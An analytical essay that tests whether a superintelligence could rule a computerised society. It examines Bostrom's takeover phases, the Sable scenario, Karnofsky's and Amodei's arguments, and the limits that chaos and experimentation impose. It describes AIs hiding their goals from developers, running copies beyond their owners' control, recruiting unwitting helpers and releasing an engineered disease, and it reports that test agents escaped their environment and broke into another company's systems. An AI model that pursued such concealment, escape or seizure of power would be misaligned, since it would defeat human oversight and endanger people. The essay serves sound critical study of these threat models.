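# Would a superintelligence be godlike in a world that runs on computers?

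## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, from physics and programming to strategy and persuasion. Some writers hold that such a system would dominate human society much as a god would. Banks, hospitals, power grids and armies run on networked computers, and these writers argue that an AI far better at programming than any human could take over those computers and rule through them.

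Definitions of superintelligence vary in how much they require. In September 2026, CBS News quoted a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risks, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The petition defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave CBS News a much more powerful example, a system or cluster of systems smarter than all eight billion people together. The difference matters because people usually face a powerful opponent together. A machine could beat each expert in her own field and still lose to a government with thousands of experts and plenty of ordinary computers working for it.

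Nobody has yet shown that a superintelligence exists. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that one "is arriving", according to the news site Common Dreams. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute had told CBS News in September that current systems come nowhere near humans' general capabilities. AI agents (models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools) do exist. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

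### From Turing to "God-like AI"

The mathematician Alan Turing discussed the possibility of machine rule in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In one, he supposed that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen each other's wits, and he concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, and scholars still disagree about how far he was joking. In the other talk, he said people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought people would still feel humbled.

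Turing could reasonably suggest switching off the power, because the computers of his day stood in single rooms. His nephew, Sir John Dermot Turing, thinks that remedy no longer works. In Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, he argues that computers now sit on redundant, distributed networks, and that nobody could switch off an AI able to spread itself across them.

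In Fredric Brown's 1954 story *Answer*, engineers join the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine. A man named Dwar Reyn asks it whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. His colleague Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. The story already contains most of the modern claim that the machine gets its power from the connection and that its rule becomes secure once people can no longer disconnect it. But it skips the hard part, which is explaining how a network of calculators could produce the lightning.

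In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument concerns how a machine might become very intelligent. His condition about docility raises the question of whether that intelligence would bring power, but doesn't settle it.

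Religious language came back in earnest in 2017, when the engineer Anthony Levandowski described his new church, Way of the Future, to *Wired*. Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church* summed up the creed as the belief that AI will one day be smarter than humans and will "effectively become a god". A passage from the *Wired* profile, Mark Harris's *Inside the First Church of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reprinted by the blog Afflictor, describes this god's body as existing equipment, with the internet as its nervous system, phones and sensors as its sense organs, and data centres as its brain.

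Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than fifty AI start-ups, brought the word "godlike" to a wider public in an essay for the *Financial Times* in April 2023. He thought the abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, understated what it stood for, so he wrote "God-like AI" instead. According to Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, Hogarth meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it. He added that nobody had built one yet.

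### Four things "godlike" can mean

The word runs together four different properties: knowing everything, being present everywhere, being able to do anything, and being impossible to resist.

Levandowski comes closest to defending the idea that a machine would know everything and be everywhere. In *Wired*'s account, his god will hear and see everything at all times through phones and sensors. Its knowledge would therefore extend only as far as those devices, and it would be "everywhere" only in the sense that computers are in many places.

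Nobody in this literature seriously argues that a superintelligence could do anything whatever. Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, comes close. According to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, he expects superintelligent AI to be "something approaching absolute power". But some tasks limit what any intelligence can achieve. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat a careful child, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. A superintelligence might drug or bribe the child to win, but it would need some way to reach her in the physical world, so its success would then depend on its physical access rather than on how clever it is.

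The remaining sense of "godlike" is being impossible to resist, and this is the one that deserves a serious test. In his essay, as quoted by Longreads, Hogarth warned of "a force beyond our control or understanding". Whether a force can be resisted depends on who faces it. An unarmed village may be unable to resist an army, even though the army doesn't know everything, isn't everywhere and obeys the laws of physics. An AI would be *effectively godlike* in this sense if it were bound by physical law but so far ahead of people in knowledge and power that they could not resist or correct it. The definition includes "correct" because people who cannot defeat a system by force may still be able to retrain it, overrule it or switch it off.

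Anything short of that is a matter of degree, and the degrees vary widely. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, notes that a democratic government is "mostly in power" in its society, and that an AI with the same authority would be mostly in power too. The government of North Korea has far more control but still falls well short of absolute power. Vinding puts total power, limited only by physics, at the far end of the scale. He also separates how much power a ruler has from how the ruler uses it, so an AI might hold a great deal of power within a democratic system or use it in a totalitarian way. An effectively godlike AI belongs near the far end of the scale, so evidence that AI could become as powerful as a government would be alarming but would not show that it could become godlike.

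Political theorists in the republican tradition hold that a ruler dominates people by having unchecked power to interfere with them, whether or not the ruler ever uses it. By this definition, a machine that could cut off a country's electricity at will, with nobody able to stop it, would dominate that country even if it never did so.

Vinding also doubts the "beyond understanding" half of Hogarth's phrase. He rejects the common comparison that a superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, because the largest step, from having no abstract concepts to having symbolic language and science, can happen only once, and humans have already taken it. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who observes that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, while humans are capable of it. I think this is a good reason to doubt that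 a superintelligence would be incomprehensible, but it does little to show that people could resist one, since a chess beginner can understand a grandmaster's moves after the fact and still lose every game.

### The argument in three steps

The case for an effectively godlike AI in a computerised world has three steps:

1. Intelligence gives access to digital systems. A machine that understands software better than the people who wrote it can find the flaws in it, or can talk employees out of their passwords.
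2. Access gives command of those systems. Once inside, the machine can make them do what it wants.
3. Command of digital systems gives power over society, because society cannot feed, pay or defend itself without them.

Any one of the three steps can fail even if the other two hold. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, given the steps before it, should give the conclusion about 51 per cent. A step may also hold only in part. For example, a machine might get into many systems but not all of them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that a swarm of AIs could soon take control of the internet. But Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News (*Could AI really take over the internet?*) that the internet has "no central switch to flip". It consists of many networks, whose routers come from different manufacturers and run different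 operating systems.

The argument usually also depends on an unstated premise that a single AI gets far ahead of everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. Vinding thinks AI is much more likely to advance across many systems at once, as an economy does. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who counts the chipmaker Intel, with its large teams of engineers and its design software, as a superhuman intelligence that has been improving its own tools for years without runaway growth. If Vinding is right, a machine that tried to seize power would face other capable machines, some of them working for its opponents.

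### Disruption, command and hold

A card payment shows why getting into a system is not the same as using it to rule. When a shopper taps a card, the shop's terminal sends a message through the card network to the shopper's bank, where a computer checks the account and sends back an approval. The banks settle up with each other later.

An intruder who wipes the network's servers causes *disruption*, meaning that the system stops working. Queues form and shops ask for cash. The intruder has done a great deal of damage but still doesn't control who pays whom.

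*Command* means making the system do what the controller wants. The intruder has to make the network approve some chosen payments and refuse others while it processes the rest normally. That requires valid credentials, knowledge of how the messages work and a way past the fraud checks. The intruder also can't wipe the servers, because a broken network can't carry out orders.

Then the banks compare their records and find that the totals disagree. Engineers cancel the stolen credentials, disconnect machines and restore clean copies, and the banks reverse the transfers they can. *Hold* means keeping command while people try to take it back. An intruder can keep command longer by hiding, or by returning faster than the engineers can clean up. It can also benefit from people's dependence on the network. If wages and food deliveries rely on it, the owners may hesitate to shut it down even when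 they know that someone else is running it.

An AI agent can command one system and thereby disrupt a larger one without commanding it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that AI agents could paralyse the internet, told CBS News that an agent might obtain an authorised user's credentials and order a power station to shut down. The agent would have commanded the station, but it would only have disrupted the surrounding region by cutting off its electricity.

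### How much of the world runs on computers

The step from commanding machines to ruling people rests on *digital dependence*, the degree to which essential services stop or degrade when computers and networks fail. No single statistic measures it. Internet use is the most familiar stand-in, and the ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, published new estimates in November. It puts 6.3 billion people online, or 76 per cent of the world's population, up from a revised 6.1 billion in 2025. Two billion remain offline. The averages conceal a wide gap between rich and poor countries:

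| ITU estimates for 2026 | World | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 76% | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | 84% | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 59% | 86% | 4% |

Internet use is also uneven within countries, with 82 per cent of people in cities online, compared with 63 per cent in rural areas. Levandowski's god, which would see and hear through phones, would have large gaps in what it could perceive.

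These figures on internet use are a poor measure of how much people depend on computers. They can understate dependence, because a farmer who has never been online may eat imported grain that came through a port run by computers. They can also overstate it, because a teenager may stream video all day and lose little except entertainment when the connection drops. The two billion people offline are harder to watch or persuade through a screen, but a failure in the systems that supply them could still affect them. The argument depends on which services stop, how soon, and whether anyone can run them by hand, and internet use does not measure any of these.

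### Four questions for any case

Past attacks, accidental failures and imagined takeovers all bear on the three steps, provided that one asks the same things of each:

- What could the attacker, or the fault, reach?
- Could it command what it reached, or only disrupt it?
- How long did the hold last once people tried to take the system back?
- Which people and machines outside the network did it need?

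The last question is easy to forget, but it matters because people can withhold electricity, spare parts or labour from a controller that relies on them. Brown's machine needed Dwar Ev to solder the final connection and throw the switch, but it needed nobody after that, so he was too late when he reached for the switch again.

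## A takeover planned by one system: Bostrom's scenario and its successors

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known account of how a single AI might go from a research project to ruling the world. Bostrom offers it as an illustration and deliberately leaves much of it vague, because he expects a superintelligence to find better plans than he can. But it is specific enough to show what computers, people and physical equipment each stage would require.

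### Six superpowers

Bostrom picks out six tasks that would matter in a struggle for power, and says a system has a *superpower* when it is vastly better than people at one of them.

| Superpower | What the AI could do with it | What it works through |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve its own design | Computers |
| Strategising | Plan towards distant goals and outwit opponents | Computers |
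| Social manipulation | Persuade people and organisations to help it | People |
| Hacking | Take over other computers, and the money or machinery they control | Computers, then machinery |
| Technology research | Design new weapons, robots and means of surveillance | Computers for the designs, laboratories and factories for the products |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy hardware, services and influence | Computers, then the people who sell these things |

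In Bostrom's scenario, the AI wins through technology research rather than by ruling through hijacked banks and power grids. Hacking plays a supporting part, and the AI uses the world's computers mainly to get things built.

### From self-improvement to open action

Bostrom calls the opening phase *pre-criticality*. Human programmers build a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own design, but at first the programmers make most of the improvements. This phase depends on people and physical resources, since somebody has to pay the engineers, buy the chips and supply the electricity.

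*Recursive self-improvement* begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers. Each improvement helps it make the next one, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and by the end it has all six superpowers. The AI does this work digitally, but on hardware that people own and maintain.

Researchers now have some data on how fast such a loop could run. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a number, *r*, for the returns to research effort. Better AI supplies more research labour, but each new discovery tends to take more labour than the last. At *r* = 1 the two effects cancel and progress keeps a steady pace. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the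 research, and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But other limits may well slow it, since experiments need chips and a large training run can take three months or more.

A year and a half is slow by the standards of Bostrom's scenario. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. A fast takeoff would probably leave one project alone in the lead, because no rival is likely to reach the same point in the same week. He thinks a moderate one could produce either a single leader or several competitors. Having several competitors would change the rest of his scenario considerably.

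During *covert preparation* the AI makes a long-range plan and hides its aims and abilities from its developers. It gains access to outside networks and collects money, computing power and human helpers. It works through computers and people, and towards the end of this phase people build its first physical equipment without knowing what it is for. A computerised society helps the AI most in this phase, because the AI can hire a contractor or order laboratory supplies without meeting anyone in person.

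The *overt implementation* phase starts once the AI is strong enough to drop the secrecy and act by physical means. Bostrom's main example is a strike with a weapon that the AI has designed and put in place beforehand. He also mentions manipulating politics or markets and hacking into existing weapons, but thinks these might be needlessly slow for a machine able to build its own infrastructure. People might also die as a side effect of its construction projects.

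The four questions used for card payments and power stations have odd answers when applied to this ending. The AI never has to keep control of a bank's servers while engineers try to win them back, because it has already removed the engineers. The final strike also doesn't depend on how many services run on computers, since a weapon of that kind would work just as well against a country of subsistence farmers. Bostrom's scenario therefore supports the claim that an AI able to invent and build far better weapons than anyone else would not need us to depend on computers. It gives less support than people often suppose to the claim that this dependence would make an AI godlike.

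### How large a lead is decisive?

Bostrom's AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, which lets it form what he calls a *singleton*, a world order in which a single decision-maker at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy. Many people who expect an advantage of this size expect a government or a company to hold it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters think that an early lead in automated AI research would widen by itself until nobody could catch up, and that the leader could use it to build weapons that easily disarm every rival. They also assume that the owners can keep the AI under control. If they can't, the result is close to Bostrom's scenario, in which the AI itself holds the advantage.

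A "decisive" advantage over a nuclear power is very hard to gain, because the leader has to stop nearly every warhead to avoid serious retaliation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who replies that countermeasures could thwart these efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one, the attacker will find all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

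An AI might care less than a government would about losing cities, but it would still care about losing data centres and power stations, which are large and hard to move. An AI that could do without them could not be deterred this way, but by then it would already have its own industry.

Some supporters of the dominance doctrine compare the holder of a superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs, an example that Amadori and colleagues cite from Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors. The comparison is useful, but mainly because it shows the importance of local allies. Cortés had steel and horses, but he also had thousands of Tlaxcalan warriors fighting beside him, and smallpox weakened the city he besieged. His small force won because many local people wanted the Aztecs to lose. An AI attempting a takeover would also need human allies, and could look for them among people who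 wanted its opponents to lose.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: from computers to biology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tell a more recent version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company trains an AI named Sable, which has its own goals and hides them. Unlike Bostrom's AI, Sable is far from all-powerful for most of the story. It runs copies of itself outside the company's control, acquires money and gets people to work for it, some of whom don't know who they are working for.

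Up to this point Sable has worked through computers and people. It begins to work with physical matter in a biological laboratory, where its plans lead to the release of an engineered disease. Many people die, and the survivors need AI to treat the sick and do the work of the dead, so they give it more computers and robots. In time Sable becomes intelligent enough to design machinery on the scale of molecules, and after that it no longer needs people.

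The laboratory step rests on several assumptions. People with the right skills and equipment must do the work without realising what it is or refusing. The disease must behave in human bodies roughly as the AI predicted, with little chance to test it first, and it is unclear how far anyone can predict biology without experiments. Governments must fail to trace the disease's origin in time, or trace it and be unable to act.

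The scenario also assumes a disaster of the right size. Sable still needs power-station crews, chip factories and lorry drivers until it has enough robots to replace them. The disease therefore has to hurt society badly enough to make people rely on AI, but not so badly that the electricity fails. Covid-19 showed that a pandemic can push much of working life onto computers while essential services keep running, so a disaster in that range is possible. But the range is narrow, and aiming for it in advance with a new disease is much harder.

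The molecular machinery at the end of the scenario needs a separate argument. Defenders point to living cells, which build complicated things out of molecules, as proof that physics allows such machines. That is a good answer to anyone who calls them impossible, but it leaves open how many failed attempts a designer would need. Evolution, the only process known to have produced cells, had billions of years and an ocean for its trial and error.

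Yudkowsky and Soares spend more time than Bostrom does on the middle period, when the AI is dangerous but still needs people. This makes their story more believable and the takeover in it easier to interrupt, because people have many chances to notice something or stop cooperating.

### Winning by numbers

Both stories depend on an AI that eventually becomes far cleverer than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity without that advantage. His Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* summarises Bostrom's superpowers, then sets them aside. He imagines AIs that can do whatever a person can do when working remotely from a computer, and no more. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs are all trying to do this together.

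His case rests on the difference between the cost of making an AI and the cost of running it. Computer scientists count the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. So the computation that went into training could instead run a copy for

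10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this is roughly 317 million years of work. Whoever trained the AI could run about 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky rounds to 300 million years and compares the copies with the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. The copies would equal about 6 per cent of that population.

The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out how long the training took. If the company's machines took a year, they can run 317 million copies at once. If they did the same training in three months, they must be four times as powerful and can run about 1.3 billion copies at once, for as long as they have electricity. The estimate is just as sensitive to how much computing power each copy needs. If each copy needs ten times as much, the machines can run only a tenth as many.

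Reaching 10³⁰ would also be expensive. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of training on this scale at about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, or a tenth of the world's annual output. It cites Cotra's estimate that the most anyone would spend on one training run will rise to about $100 billion by 2040. Computing would have to become a hundred times cheaper to fit that budget.

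In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. Karnofsky's 317 million is more than ten thousand times as many. Reaching that number by 2036 would require the count to double about every nine months, which is fast but not absurd for this industry. The count covers only one platform, so it may understate how many agents the company's chips could run. But an agent in 2026 is not a copy of a capable human worker, so comparing the two numbers also makes the gap look smaller than it is. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, so people were still more closely involved in the rest.

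Chan and colleagues make a newer estimate of the same kind. They think that if AI reached the level of expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's existing computers could support a workforce equal to at least millions of top researchers. That is far below Karnofsky's number, but it requires no new hardware, and leading AI companies now employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate still supports his basic point that once a company can copy a skilled worker like a file, it can have an enormous number of them very quickly.

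It is much less clear what they could do with those numbers. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, whose author claims no special expertise, raises the problem of how a manager would cope with a million new staff arriving at once. It also points out that turning designs into products requires building prototypes, running trials and satisfying regulators. Millions of minds can produce drug designs in parallel, but that doesn't shorten a two-year trial. The author still finds an AI takeover plausible, and thinks this conclusion doesn't depend much on having hundreds of millions of copies. For example, governments might guard AI research in fortified military sites, which would give a hostile AI a well-defended base.

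Karnofsky supports his conclusion by comparing AIs without bodies to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He says we would be right to worry about those people, so we should worry about the AIs too. But the people on the other planet grow their own food and generate their own power, so they would survive if we cut the connection. The AIs depend on our buildings and electricity, and their chips wear out. Karnofsky accepts that a takeover would be harder because people can unplug servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find some way round this, which his numbers don't establish.

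They also don't establish that the AIs would act together. Karnofsky responds to the idea that rival AIs would keep one another in check by arguing that what matters is the total strength of the AIs against that of humans. This is correct if all the AIs take the same side, but if half of them work loyally for their owners, humans have 150 million skilled AIs defending them around the clock.

### A country of geniuses

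Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and it can use whatever a person can use through a computer. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser on the day a country appears with 50 million inhabitants, each able to take ten cognitive actions for every one that people elsewhere take. He writes that this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He adds that people rightly had the same worry about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, so a much smarter country should worry them too.

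But those two countries had coal, steel, farmland and millions of soldiers, and neither took over the world. A country in a data centre has no territory or army, and it imports all its electricity from the places it would have to conquer. An ordinary country in that position would be easy to blockade.

Amodei calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument, but replies that the geniuses could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of new ones. They could also manipulate or pay people, and he notes that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. Paying people is the most convincing of these replies because it needs no new technology. A builder who pours concrete for a warehouse seldom asks who owns it. But hired help works only while each job looks ordinary, so it would be much more useful to an AI preparing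 in secret than to one openly at war with its workers' families. To act openly, the AI would need robots or people who knowingly helped it.

Amodei doesn't predict a takeover. He thinks the important question is whether an AI would choose to attempt one, and he rejects the view that advanced AI will inevitably seek power. He writes that people who don't build AI systems badly underestimate how easily "clean-sounding stories" about AI turn out to be wrong. This warning is sensible, but it should also apply to his own story. He is more confident about how 50 million AI models would conquer a planet than about how AI models behave, even though he has far more evidence about their behavior in tests.

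### The missing pathway and the chess player's reply

Several analysts make a more general complaint of this kind. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds that writers mostly describe the danger of extinction in "comparatively vague" terms, without concrete steps from what AI can do now to a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain separately how the harm starts and spreads, why nobody stops it, and why no scattered group of people survives and recovers. They write that evidence for one step doesn't carry over to the rest, and that a brilliant result on a cognitive test is not evidence for the whole route.

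Defenders of these scenarios usually answer with an analogy to chess. Someone playing a top chess program can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make, since anyone who could predict the moves would play as well as the program. Yudkowsky and Soares treat their own story this way, as they don't expect events to follow Sable's plan and claim to know only the ending.

This works as a reply to critics, who sometimes ask for an exact plan, find a flaw in it and conclude that we are safe. A cleverer opponent would have seen the flaw too and done something else. It would also adapt as it went along. In a reply to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader argues that intelligence is less about predicting events than about steering them, so an AI would not need to foresee everything at the start.

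But we can predict the result of a chess game for reasons that have little to do with intelligence in general. The two sides start with equal armies, the rules are fixed, and the weaker player can't add pieces or shut down the game. Most importantly, people have watched strong players beat weak ones in millions of games. In a takeover, humans would start with nearly all the physical resources and could change the rules along the way, and there is no record of earlier cases to consult. A large enough handicap on the stronger side would save the weaker one, so the outcome depends on the starting position as well as on skill.

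The analogy also assumes that there is a way to win. In noughts and crosses, even the cleverest player can't force a win. Defenders of the analogy don't have to name the AI's winning moves, but they do need some reason to think it has any when it starts in a data centre that other people supply with power.

One argument for these scenarios is that the AI needs only one route to work. Suppose there are five independent routes to a takeover, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. This is a serious argument, and it explains why refuting scenarios one at a time doesn't settle the question. Its weak point is the assumption that the routes are independent. Bostrom's weapons, Sable's disease and Karnofsky's army of copies all require the AI to stay unnoticed while it prepares, to get people to do physical work, and to keep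 its electricity until it can generate its own. If one of those conditions fails, several routes fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that blocking one route proves little about safety until someone has checked the alternatives and the weaknesses they share.

The chess analogy works best for contests that resemble chess, such as finding flaws in software, where an attacker can try thousands of moves quickly and see at once whether they work. It is much weaker in a laboratory or a factory, where every move takes time and materials, and someone else owns the building.

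### What the god scenario does to its readers

In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) describes how a story of this kind came to dominate his thinking. He pictured a superintelligent machine that would arrive suddenly and "wield complete power over humanity". If asked, he would have given this much less than a 50 per cent chance, but he kept returning to it and gave little thought to other possibilities, such as people keeping direct control of a superintelligence, or AI improving slowly over a long period.

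He suggests that the scenario preoccupied him because he liked science fiction, placed a high value on intelligence, and first met the idea in a very well-written blog post. His profession had also taught him to take unlikely disasters seriously. Research on other scenarios eventually made him less preoccupied with this one, partly because he began to see how he could be useful in them.

Wulfsohn's complaint is that the god scenario shaped which ideas came to him and what he felt like working on, even though he could put it aside when someone asked him for a probability. He still thought it a real possibility that people should prepare for, and he credits the excitement around it with drawing him and others into work on AI safety. He doesn't claim to know that it has led other people into bad decisions.

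One person's account of his own thinking is thin evidence about a whole field, but the habit he describes is easy to recognise. A reader who has just followed Sable from a server to the end of the world will find it hard to take an interest in an AI that partly controls a port for a week. Replying to a comment on his essay, Wulfsohn said he worried most about an outcome in which no machine took over. Several world powers would get advanced AI at about the same time and keep control of it, and the world's institutions and problems would stay much the same.

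## How far intelligence alone goes: chaos, experiments and chess at odds

How much power a mind gains by becoming cleverer depends on the task, although takeover stories rely on the gain being large. Extra intelligence doesn't help at noughts and crosses, because people already play it perfectly. It may also help very little at a task too hard for any mind to do well. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023) that predicting the future is often such a task.

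In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. He concluded that the future would be as plain to it as the past. Heninger and Johnson reply that such a mind would need perfect measurements as well as perfect reasoning, and that nobody can make a perfect measurement in our universe.

### How errors grow

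A system is *chaotic* if small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's initial error is δ and it grows at a rate λ. After a time t the error has reached δe^(λt). The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better instruments make δ smaller, but the horizon depends on the logarithm of δ, so it lengthens very slowly. If errors double every two days, making measurements a thousand times more accurate adds only about twenty days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement adds another twenty days. Extending the horizon by a year would take measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate.

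*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports a test of this on a very simple system, in which a number is squared and then reduced by 1.9 once every second. A forecaster who starts with an error of one part in ten billion can follow the sequence for 49 seconds. Making the starting value a million times more accurate extends this to only 74 seconds.

For real weather, the same paper cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data. The formula alone would let the horizon keep growing as long as the measurements kept improving. But small eddies in the air change much faster than large storms, so tiny errors double much faster than big ones, and each improvement in the measurements adds less time than the last. To take invented numbers, if halving the error added eight days the first time, then four, then two, and so on, the total would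 never pass sixteen. According to Heninger and Johnson, today's simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. A superintelligence that forecast the weather as well as physics allows would therefore extend useful forecasts by less than a week.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes from this that the abilities of superintelligent machines "may only be minimally, if at all, greater" than ours. I don't think its evidence supports that, since many tasks that matter in a struggle for power aren't chaotic. A flaw in a program, for example, usually behaves the same way each time, so an attacker who understands it can use it again. The paper also concedes that a small lead in prediction can be worth a lot, giving the example of a machine that could dominate trading by predicting the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals.

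Heninger and Johnson are more careful. They say that a superintelligence may do much better than people at many tasks, and that even in chaotic systems it can often predict averages. A casino doesn't know where the ball will land on the next spin, but it knows roughly how much it will earn this year. (In some chaotic systems the averages themselves shift unpredictably, and then even this fails.)

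### Steering instead of predicting

One reader objected to the essay that intelligence is more for steering events than for predicting them. This is easiest to see in pinball, which is chaotic. An expert can't say where the ball will be in a minute, but he can keep it where his flippers can still reach it. People cope with weather the same way, by building roofs and storing grain instead of trying to forecast next year's storms.

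The objection is right, and the formula shows how often the controller must step in. If Δ is now the largest error the controller can still undo, t is the longest it can leave the system alone between corrections. If errors double every two days, and the controller can measure errors a hundred times smaller than the largest it can fix, it has to make a correction at least once every thirteen days. A controller that does this can keep the system on course for years, even though it can never predict the system's behavior a month ahead.

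Steering fails when the controller can't see the system, can't push it hard enough or loses contact for too long. It also gets much harder when someone else pushes back. A much weaker player with his own flippers at the other end of the pinball table could ruin the expert's game, provided he reacted faster. An AI that steers a society through its networks would need to stay connected to them, and people who noticed could try to break that connection or undo each push as it came.

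Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos might also protect people from manipulation. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make it harder to gain precise, long-term control of a person. That seems plausible when the target is one chosen person, such as the head of an army. The argument is less reassuring when any person will do. A fraudster who sends a million emails can succeed without knowing in advance who will reply.

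### Thinking and experiments

A superintelligence would have to do more than predict known systems. Bostrom's AI wins by inventing new weapons, and inventing them requires finding out how the world works. Writers disagree sharply about how much of this it could learn by thinking alone.

At one extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* that people badly underestimate how much a powerful mind could learn from very little data. In the story, a civilisation of geniuses works out from a very slow trickle of signals that its universe is a simulation run by less intelligent beings, and eventually escapes. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame.

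Thinking of a theory is much easier than finding out whether it is true. For an apple falling near the ground, Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by around one part in a billion, while a webcam picture is perhaps a thousand pixels high. The camera can't record so small a difference, and no amount of thought can recover it from the three frames. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he says only that the machine would be considering general relativity and might still prefer Newton. But an AI designing a weapon needs to know which theory is right, or at least which design works.

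Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, took nearly the opposite view in 2017. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, and those can't go faster than the cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

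An AI could run experiments in simulation instead of in the real world. Kelly objects that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that people must check it against reality to learn whether the missing part mattered. This is true, but a model can leave out a great deal and still be very useful. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and it often replaces months of laboratory work. Kelly could fairly point out that AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

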